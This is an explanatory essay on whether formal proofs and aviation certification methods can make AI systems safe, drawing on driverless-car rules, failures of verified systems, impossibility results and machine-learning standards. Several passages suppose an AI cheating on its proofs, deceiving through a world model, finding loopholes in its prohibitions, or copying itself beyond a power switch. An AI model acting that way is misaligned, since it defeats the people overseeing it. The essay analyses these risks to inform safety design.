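The reply concedes that the approach is unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. It also excludes AI that could discover and exploit new physics. It recommends the approach for electricity grids, supply chains and secure software, where people understand the science well. That is a reasonable defence of the research programme, but it does not support the claim that proof is the only path to controlling AI in general.

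### Rules for a safe car

Driverless cars show how much a proof can depend on its assumptions. In 2017, researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). One rule gives the shortest safe distance behind another car. It assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can, at rate B. The car behind may speed up at rate a during its reaction time t, and then brakes at rate b or harder. If the car behind is travelling at speed v and the one in front at speed w, the distance is

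d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b − w² ÷ 2B.

The first two terms are how far the car behind travels before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is how far the car in front travels while stopping. Suppose both cars are doing 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), the reaction time is one second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. The safe distance is then

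30 + 1 + 128 − 56 = 103 metres.

If the car behind keeps this distance of 103 metres and the assumptions hold, it will not hit the car in front. But if worn tyres reduce its braking from 4 to 3 metres per second squared, it needs 145 metres. At 103 metres, it would hit the stopped car at about 58 kilometres an hour. The formula would still be correct, but the car would not have met its assumptions.

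In an online debate about provably safe cars, a supporter of RSS first wrote that if everyone followed the rules, such a car would "have" accidents only if its sensors were wrong. A critic pointed to slippery roads and to pedestrians who don't behave as the rules assume. The supporter then added exceptions for illegal and unexpected behaviour and changed "have" to "cause", which made the guarantee mainly about blame. If a human driver runs into the back of a car that follows RSS, the guarantee still holds, even if the passengers get hurt. Many of Waymo's serious crashes are of this kind.

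RSS also takes the positions and speeds of other road users as given, but a driverless car has to estimate them using sensors and neural networks. Engineers have to test how often those estimates are wrong, and the guarantee for the whole car can't be stronger than that evidence.

The car's neural network could still do the driving while a simple program, mathematically proven correct, blocks any command that breaks the rules. Critics doubt that such a program could be strict enough to guarantee safety and still let the car get anywhere. The program could easily check the car's following distance, but the chance that a child will run out from behind a parked van is much harder to express as a formula.

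### Proved systems that failed

When a verified system fails, its proof may still be valid. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers at once and have to keep their data consistent. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results, but none were in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were where verified code met unverified code, such as the code that handles files and network messages, and others were in the specifications and the verification tools.

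In another case, the specification was too narrow. Researchers had proved that the usual method of setting up a secure Wi-Fi connection kept the encryption key secret. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could trick a device into installing the same key twice, which reset a counter and let the attacker decrypt messages. The proof still held because the key stayed secret, but the specification had not covered reinstalling it.

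Many proofs about neural networks treat the network's numbers as exact, but computers round them, so a property that has been proved can fail when the network runs. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited such errors in image classifiers. A verifier had proved that no small change to certain pictures could alter the classifier's answer, but they found small changes that did alter it when the network ran on a real computer.

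Rounding is still a problem for VNN-COMP. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated conditions by a tiny margin, so the judges could in principle count one tool's proof of a property and another tool's refutation of it as both correct. In 2026, the organisers required the input to meet the conditions exactly and ran every counterexample through the same software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that some borderline cases will still depend on how a particular computer does arithmetic.

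Verifiers also have bugs. Agate, an entrant in a 2026 competition for verifiers, returned invalid counterexamples because of a last-minute programming error. The competition takes away 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one. It also includes some problems with known answers to catch tools that claim false proofs.

Finally, the hardware may not behave as the proof assumes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. For instance, rapidly reading one row of memory cells can flip bits in the next row. If a cosmic ray flipped a bit in the JetBlue A320's flight-control computer, a proof that the software was correct would not have prevented that.

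### When AI writes the proofs

Proofs have been rare in ordinary software mainly because they take so much work. seL4, the core of an operating system, has about 8,700 lines of code, and proving it correct took about 20 person-years. If AI cut that work by a factor of a thousand, it would take one person about a week.

AI is already helping to build verification tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It came second among the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026.

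People don't have to trust an AI that writes a proof in a formal language. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check each step. If the AI makes a mistake or tries to cheat, the checker rejects the proof. An untrusted AI could therefore supply programs with proofs, and people could run only the programs whose proofs pass.

The checker confirms only that the program meets the specification, which may be wrong. Suppose the specification for a program that sorts a list of names requires only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, because an empty list is never out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same names as the input. This omission is easy to see, but one in the specification for a power grid may not be.

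AI can also suggest specifications and look for cases where they allow something people don't want. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* warns against leaving the world model entirely to AI, because the guarantee would then inherit the AI's mistakes, or its deceptions if it had aims of its own. As proofs become easier to produce, it will become practical to verify far more software, but people will still have to decide what to prove, and to check that the model matches the world.

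### What the impossibility results rule out

Some researchers argue that it is mathematically impossible to prove advanced AI safe. One version of the argument starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program, and Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to essentially every question about what programs do. Suppose a procedure could tell, for every program, whether it would ever do something unsafe. For any program P, someone could then write a new program that runs P harmlessly and does something unsafe when P stops. The new program is unsafe exactly when P stops, so the procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

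In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues concluded from this that nobody could ensure the safety of a superintelligence, because it might run any program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Cambridge research centre CSER, points out that Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but not a proof about a particular program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, and engineers can write more complicated programs in ways that make them easier to verify.

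CSER adds that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That is less reassuring now that AI agents routinely write and run programs. A gatekeeper could still refuse to run any program without a valid proof of safety. It would sometimes reject a safe program, but Rice's theorem rules out only a gatekeeper that accepts every safe program and rejects every unsafe one.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove a related result from three strict definitions:

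- An AI system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Researchers have proved that no AI system can be safe, trusted and able to solve every problem that people can. Safe here means that the system never makes false claims, and trusted means that people assume it is safe. In the simplest version of the proof, the system's task is to say whether programs always stop. The researchers write a program, G, that asks the system whether G itself always stops. If the system says yes, G runs forever, and if it gives any other answer, G stops at once. A safe system can't say yes, because the answer would then be false. People who trust the system can therefore work out that G stops, which is a problem the system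 can't solve.

"Safe" here means never saying anything false, and the system stays safe by answering "don't know". The proof therefore doesn't show that a safe system must sometimes do harm. It shows that there is at least one question the system can't answer, and the one it constructs is about the system itself. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions might allow all three properties at once and could still be useful in practice.

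Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that checking whether an AI system is safe is coNP-complete. Roughly, this means that anyone with a counterexample can quickly show that the system is unsafe, but no known method can quickly confirm safety in every case. For a powerful AI, he says, a check could take longer than the age of the universe.

Results showing that neural networks are hard to verify are about the hardest cases. One VNN-COMP benchmark turns logic puzzles from a famously hard class into small neural networks, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such puzzle. Some networks are not hard to verify, as the proofs about ACAS Xu show.

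Yao also argues that safe systems are a vanishingly small share of all possible systems, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. But whole numbers are a vanishingly small share of all numbers, and people find them easily because they don't choose numbers at random. Yao concludes that no AI system can be "safety-critical" in the engineering sense, because engineers would have to list every way it could fail, and people use AI only where such a list is impossible. ACAS Xu is a counterexample to the second premise, because each of its networks has five inputs with known ranges, and engineers can state in advance what counts as bad advice.

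## Whether aviation's methods work for AI

Airliners have become extremely safe, although neither testing nor proof could have shown in advance that they would be. According to the airline trade body IATA (2026), the world's airlines had one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, compared with one per 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016. At the 2021 to 2025 rate, a person who flew once a day would be in a fatal accident about once in 15,000 years. In 2025 there were eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights, two of which caused more than three quarters of the 394 deaths on board.

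That record depends on airlines and airports as well as aircraft. Over the same five years, African airlines' jets had 5.37 accidents of all kinds per million flights, and North Asian airlines' jets had 0.14. Airlines in both regions fly many of the same models, so much of the difference probably comes from maintenance, training, runways and oversight.

### How airliners became reliable

John Downer, who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol, thinks people misunderstand how the industry did this. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) describes an official method in which engineers test components and then use calculations about redundancy to show that the whole system will hardly ever fail. But a test resembles real flight only in the ways that somebody thought to copy. To find out whether an engine can survive hitting birds, engineers run it at full power and fire freshly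 killed birds into it from a cannon. They avoid thawed birds, which have lost moisture, but experts still argue about which species to use, how many and at what speed. The redundancy calculations have similar gaps. An aircraft can fly after losing one engine, but a flock of birds may well hit both.

Small errors like these matter little if a system is allowed to fail once in 10,000 hours. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer calls the climb from 99.99 per cent reliability to 99.999 per cent and beyond a "march of nines". With each extra nine, engineers have to anticipate events ten times as rare, and sooner or later they will miss one.

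Yet most airliners have turned out about as reliable as the calculations predicted. Downer argues that this is because regulators in practice rely on the record of earlier aircraft. Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical planes for many hours a day, so rare faults show up. Investigators find the causes, sometimes after years of searching the ocean floor, and manufacturers correct the design. Manufacturers change little else, so the lessons still apply to the next model. For example, airliners have rounded windows because two de Havilland Comets broke up in the 1950s after cracks formed at the corners of their square windows. Pressure tests had not revealed the problem.

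Because of this caution, manufacturers adopted computerised flight controls and composite materials in airliners only after decades of military use, even though both were expected to make aircraft lighter and cut fuel bills.

Concorde is Downer's main example of what happens when designers depart from the usual pattern. It had an unusual wing, a movable nose, special alloys and pairs of engines in shared housings, an arrangement the rules forbid on other airliners. British regulators had worked out the one-in-a-billion figure for Concorde. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years. One crashed near Paris in July 2000. At today's average accident rate, the chance of any fatal accident in that many flights would be under 1 per cent. Airliners of Concorde's time were less safe than today's, but Downer still puts its accident rate at roughly ten times that of conventional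 designs.

One crash is weak evidence for a general theory, and part of Downer's theory is hard to test. Other researchers found that many aviation engineers consider composite airliners a radical innovation. Downer replies that this only shows how conservative the industry is, but if every new technology that works counts as a small change, no success could count against his theory. Computerised flight controls are a difficult case for it. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* says they had caused no deaths in over 25 years of operation, and credits the redundancy, proofs and deliberate fault tests used in developing the early designs. Military experience surely helped too, but it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

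Downer is more convincing about what other industries can borrow from aviation. In 2011, there were about 400 working nuclear reactors. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, they would have had only about a tenth of the experience needed to confirm the reliability regulators require. Their designs also vary so much that, after Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts said those accidents had little bearing on other plants. Downer points out that one plant's safe years would then have little bearing on other plants either. He cites an estimate of one serious meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, a rate about three times the American limit for core damage. *Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024) extends these doubts to deep-sea drilling platforms and the systems behind nuclear deterrence.

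### Models that last a few months

General-purpose AI has plenty of experience in service, since a popular chatbot answers billions of messages a day, but it lacks the stable design because developers replace their models every few months. Many of the lessons aviation learns from service are too specific to carry over to a new design. Downer's example is the way metal fatigues around a certain pattern of rivets, in parts with a particular manufacturing flaw, in damp and salty air. Engineers who redesign the joint may have to learn again how it fatigues. Similarly, a developer may train a model to refuse a request it should not have answered, then find that the next model answers the same request when it is worded differently.

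Some lessons carry over from one language model to the next because successive models have similar structures and training. An attack that works on one model often works on others. Developers can therefore try old attacks on each new model, although this only tests for failures that people have already found.

A developer that wanted aviation's kind of evidence could keep one model unchanged for hospitals or power stations and release newer ones first for uses where mistakes do less harm. Aviation did roughly this by using new technology in military aircraft before airliners. The hospitals and power stations would have to use an inferior model for years, and AI companies have less reason to accept that than aircraft manufacturers, who lose sales if passengers think their planes are unsafe. Aviation's methods are better suited to driverless taxis, which do one job in known cities. Their maker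 can collect years of experience with similar software if it keeps updates small.

### What engineers know before they build

In 2021, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that AI developers would "get there" if they adopted the safety practices common in other engineering professions. He called the wholesale rejection of those practices one of the dumbest mistakes that very smart people had ever made. A year later, he imagined hundreds of pages of documents specifying how an AI should behave in each area of use and how much error to accept.

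Steven Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, quotes these remarks and explains why he disagrees. Before he became an AI safety researcher, he worked as a physicist at an engineering firm. His colleagues there built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and part of the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. He says that engineers who build things that have to work

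- know exactly what the device should do in every situation they care about
- know the conditions it will face, such as heat, vibration or deliberate attack
- understand it well enough to calculate how the whole will perform from the properties of its parts
- run tests that produce detailed measurements, and compare these with the predictions to find out what they have missed
- test the whole device at full scale in realistic conditions, if they can
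- check every step of the construction, and work for an organisation that studies its faults and near misses.

Byrnes argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can't meet even the first requirement. By AGI he means AI that could, for instance, found a company and run it alone for years. His colleagues could specify that a sensor must report a certain quantity every few milliseconds, with noise within a stated limit. Nobody could have given Jeff Bezos such a specification when he founded Amazon in 1994, because much of the company's later business, such as cloud computing, did not exist yet. An AGI would be valuable because it could do things nobody had thought to specify.

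Byrnes concludes that AI needs these practices anyway. The solar probe's builders could test for heat and radiation separately, but the first flight through the Sun's atmosphere had to succeed. He thinks the same is true of the first AGIs with a chance to take power permanently. He calls the practices the minimum for making the task "very difficult" rather than "hopeless", but admits that he doesn't know how to apply them. The specification would probably have to describe an AGI's motives rather than its actions.

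Byrnes rejects the objection that a specification only needs to say what an AI must not do, such as break the law. He argues that a capable AI would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions. If developers could make the AI follow the spirit of a list, a single line telling it not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages.

That is a good argument against relying on a document to make an AI safe, but engineers also write specifications so that everyone knows in advance what counts as a failure. NASA's managers could treat eroded seals as a safety margin partly because they were free to change their minds about what counted as one. A commenter on Byrnes's essay noted that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots, covering bioweapons, medical advice and whether the chatbot is conscious. These specifications can't guarantee good behaviour, but testers can use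 them to judge whether a chatbot has misbehaved.

### Dry tracks and cold rain

Another commenter thought Byrnes had set the wrong test. The commenter argued that engineers can make a car's brakes reliable without solving every problem that cars cause, and that AI developers could likewise aim to resist a particular kind of attack 99.99 per cent of the time. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. The car may be reliable there and still crash at speed in cold rain. He distinguishes reliability, which is doing a specific thing in a specific situation, from robustness, which is continuing to work when the situation changes. He thinks language models are much better at reliability than at robustness.

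The difference affects the average even if the unfamiliar conditions are uncommon. Suppose a car completes 99.99 per cent of its trips on dry roads but only 10 per cent in cold rain, and 1 per cent of trips are in cold rain. Its overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 0.009,

about 90 times the rate on the dry track. Nearly all the failures come from conditions that the track could not reproduce. This is the problem of distribution shift, and more laps of the same track won't solve it. Engineers have to drive in the rain, keep the car out of it, or understand tyres well enough to predict what will happen.

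Byrnes doubts that gradual progress would help with AGI. If people fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he says, it is no use testing one a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful. This is true if the tests show only whether the atmosphere caught fire. But in his own list he recommends tests that produce measurements, and measurements from small bombs could confirm or correct a theory that predicts what the big one will do. AI does not yet have such a theory.

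Aviation's methods are more promising for AIs limited to narrow tasks. A commenter suggested restricting the most capable AIs to work such as mathematical proofs, which people can check without letting the AI act in the world. This restriction would avoid much of the distribution shift, but it would also rule out the autonomous companies that Byrnes expects people to want.

Others hoped that many AIs could watch one another, so that a few bad ones would do little harm. This works only if the AIs fail independently, and copies of one model share its faults. An engineer of large cloud systems added that beyond about 99.9 per cent reliability, each further improvement costs far more than the last. Higher reliability also means fewer features and slower changes, which AI companies have so far been reluctant to accept.

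### What number would an engineer double?

An engineer can add a safety margin by thickening a beam to double its strength, because a stronger beam is reliably less likely to break. A neural network has billions of adjustable numbers, but nobody knows of one that can be changed to make the network reliably safer in the same way. Doubling the size of the network might reduce its mistakes but also make it better at getting around its safeguards. More training might fix one fault and introduce another.

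It is easier to apply a safety margin to what a network is allowed to do than to the network itself. A company that could survive losing $10,000 might let its purchasing agent spend no more than $100 a day. That is a safety factor of 100 on the daily loss, and it holds however badly the agent behaves, as long as the agent can't change the limit. A developer could also require the network to be 99 per cent confident before it acts, instead of 90 per cent. That would help with familiar inputs, but a network can be very confident and wrong about something unlike its training data.

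### How aviation treats machine learning

Manufacturers want to put AI in aircraft, so aviation regulators have to decide whether their own methods work for it. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, gives perception in poor visibility and prediction of the best flight path as examples of tasks that conventional programs do not handle easily.

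Under the existing software guidelines, engineers trace code back to the requirements it fulfils. They can't do this for the numbers that a network has learned. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are therefore writing a separate standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Slides that their joint committee presented at an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give the limits of the first edition:

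- The model must be frozen, which means that it stops learning before it enters service.
- It must have learned by supervised training, from examples labelled with the right answers.
- Its assurance level can be no higher than C, the level for software that could contribute to a major failure condition. If the hazard analysis calls for Level A or B, the developer can't use the standard.

Level C roughly matches the limit of what testing can show, though the committee does not give this as its reason for choosing it. A major failure condition is allowed about once in 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, confirming that rate takes 300,000 hours without a failure, or about four months with a hundred test units. Confirming the limit for a hazardous condition would take the same hundred units 34 years.

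The committee received about 1,800 comments in the first ballot and hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A study of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027.

The European regulator, EASA, is also writing rules. Its first proposal, from November 2025, covers AI that assists people or works with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had received the public comments but not yet responded, and that a second proposal would cover particular parts of aviation. A draft concept paper that EASA published in June 2026 goes further and discusses systems that act with nobody present, but concept papers are guidance, not law.

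According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of that draft, EASA thinks no one can currently certify general AI. It would allow some use of language models, under strict limits on how much harm a failure could do. Developers have to declare an operational domain, the exact conditions in which the system is meant to work. They can't trace an output to a requirement, so they show instead that the system produced it within the declared conditions. EASA would forbid using the system outside those conditions.

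A declared domain helps only if someone can tell when the system has left it. This is simple for a limit on altitude or speed, but much harder when a camera image differs from the training images in a way nobody thought to list. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators have not yet issued guidelines on the tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives.

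Another proposal in the draft would let a system that makes flying safer overall qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. The proposal gives some weight to the argument that AI should be compared with what it replaces.

The US FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety likewise separates models that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service, and favours introducing AI gradually, starting with low-risk uses. Today's leading chatbots would not qualify for any safety-related job under the first edition of ARP6983, because their training includes reinforcement learning. Aviation therefore has no agreed way to hold AI to its standards, except for small models that no longer learn and whose failure would not be expected to kill anyone.

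Shaw's July 2026 keynote, *Correctness, confidence, and context*, gives a more general reason. Generative AI makes statistical predictions, so she thinks any assurance about its results has to be probabilistic. She also warns that software engineers check data less often than code. This matters for AI because a neural network is mostly data. The security company CrowdStrike, for example, validated its last code release in February 2024, but treated a configuration file it sent out that July as mere data. The file was faulty and caused outages on 8.5 million Windows computers.

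### Guarding a component that nobody understands

If engineers can't assure a learned component, they can build the rest of the system to limit the damage from the component's mistakes. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby recommend this in their 2024 paper *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. In their view, classical assurance requires engineers to thoroughly understand any critical component, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. The two therefore want to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards, some of them conventional programs that engineers can assure to a high standard.

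But a guard often needs the same information about its surroundings as the AI. A conventional program can stop an aircraft from banking too steeply because ordinary sensors measure the angle. To stop a car from hitting a cyclist, it needs the cyclist's position, which usually has to come from another neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several different kinds of perception and dividing the operating conditions into small, well-defined pieces that engineers can examine separately. These measures reduce the problem but don't remove it, because two networks may both fail to recognise a cyclist in fog.

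For language models, a simple guard can control actions, such as bank transfers above a limit, more easily than words.

### The 737 MAX

Aviation's methods can also fail on an ordinary airliner. Boeing added a program called MCAS to the 737 MAX so that it would handle like earlier 737s. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply. Faulty readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

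The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The single-failure rule would have forbidden this, and might have prevented the crashes, if engineers had classed an unwanted activation as catastrophic. Boeing had classed it as major in normal flight because it wrongly assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Its simulator tests had not included the other alarms that a bad sensor would set off, and most pilots had never heard of MCAS.

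*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* blames the 737 MAX crashes on self-certification, because the FAA had left much of the assessment to Boeing's own staff. Downer attributes them to avoidable design shortcomings, whereas most mechanical failures of modern airliners come from subtle surprises. He also mentions that the policy of changing designs slowly has a weakness, because regulators can never define exactly what counts as a light modification. MCAS, for example, was nominally a small addition to a design from the 1960s.

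AI developers make similar assumptions about people when they say a human will approve an agent's actions. Someone who has approved 500 harmless requests in a day may not read the next one carefully. EASA (2026) warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and tells authorities to ask whether the person's role is realistic when things go wrong. A developer that relies on human approval to put its system in a lower risk class should have to test that approval with tired people and misleading alarms.

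### Practices that need no failure rate

Some of aviation's practices are useful even if nobody knows how often a system fails. Countries that have signed the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, must investigate accidents and report what they find, but IATA found that only 63 per cent of investigations of accidents between 2019 and 2023 had produced reports in line with the treaty. The share ranged from 81 per cent in the former Soviet region to 19 per cent in Africa. IATA now collects the safety recommendations from final reports in one place, so that an airline can learn from a crash on another continent.

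If a developer keeps the exact model, its instructions and its logs, AI investigators can repeat a failure as often as they like. Aviation investigators lack this advantage because a crashed aircraft can't fly again. But AI investigators would need a legal right to that material. METR could examine only what its agreement with OpenAI covered, whereas the NTSB chooses its own questions and publishes the answers.

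Fail-safe design also transfers to AI, if designers assume that the model itself will fail. They would identify the worst thing an agent could do with its permissions, then remove permissions until the worst outcome is tolerable. One commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed a switch, disconnected from any network, that cuts the power to a data centre. Engineers could make such a switch very reliable without understanding the AI, but someone would still have to notice the danger in time, and the switch would be useless once the AI had copied itself elsewhere. Downer similarly argues that if nobody can know the probability of a reactor meltdown, governments should plan for one, for example by preparing larger evacuations and reconsidering whether to build several reactors on one site.

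Aviation regulators can also ground every aircraft of a type. They withdrew Concorde's certificate after the Paris crash and grounded the fleet for over a year. In 2025, they required repairs to thousands of Airbus A320s after an incident in which nobody died. They were slower with the 737 MAX. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the MCAS software, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on it. The second crash came less than five months after the first, and the FAA then grounded the MAX for 20 months.

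A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it in minutes, far faster than an airline can ground a fleet. But its customers need a fallback. A hospital that had no other way to work might refuse to switch off a faulty model. Damage may also remain after a withdrawal. CrowdStrike sent out a corrected file within hours, but people had to restart many of the computers by hand, and the disruption lasted for days. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so its developer has to find the serious faults before releasing it.
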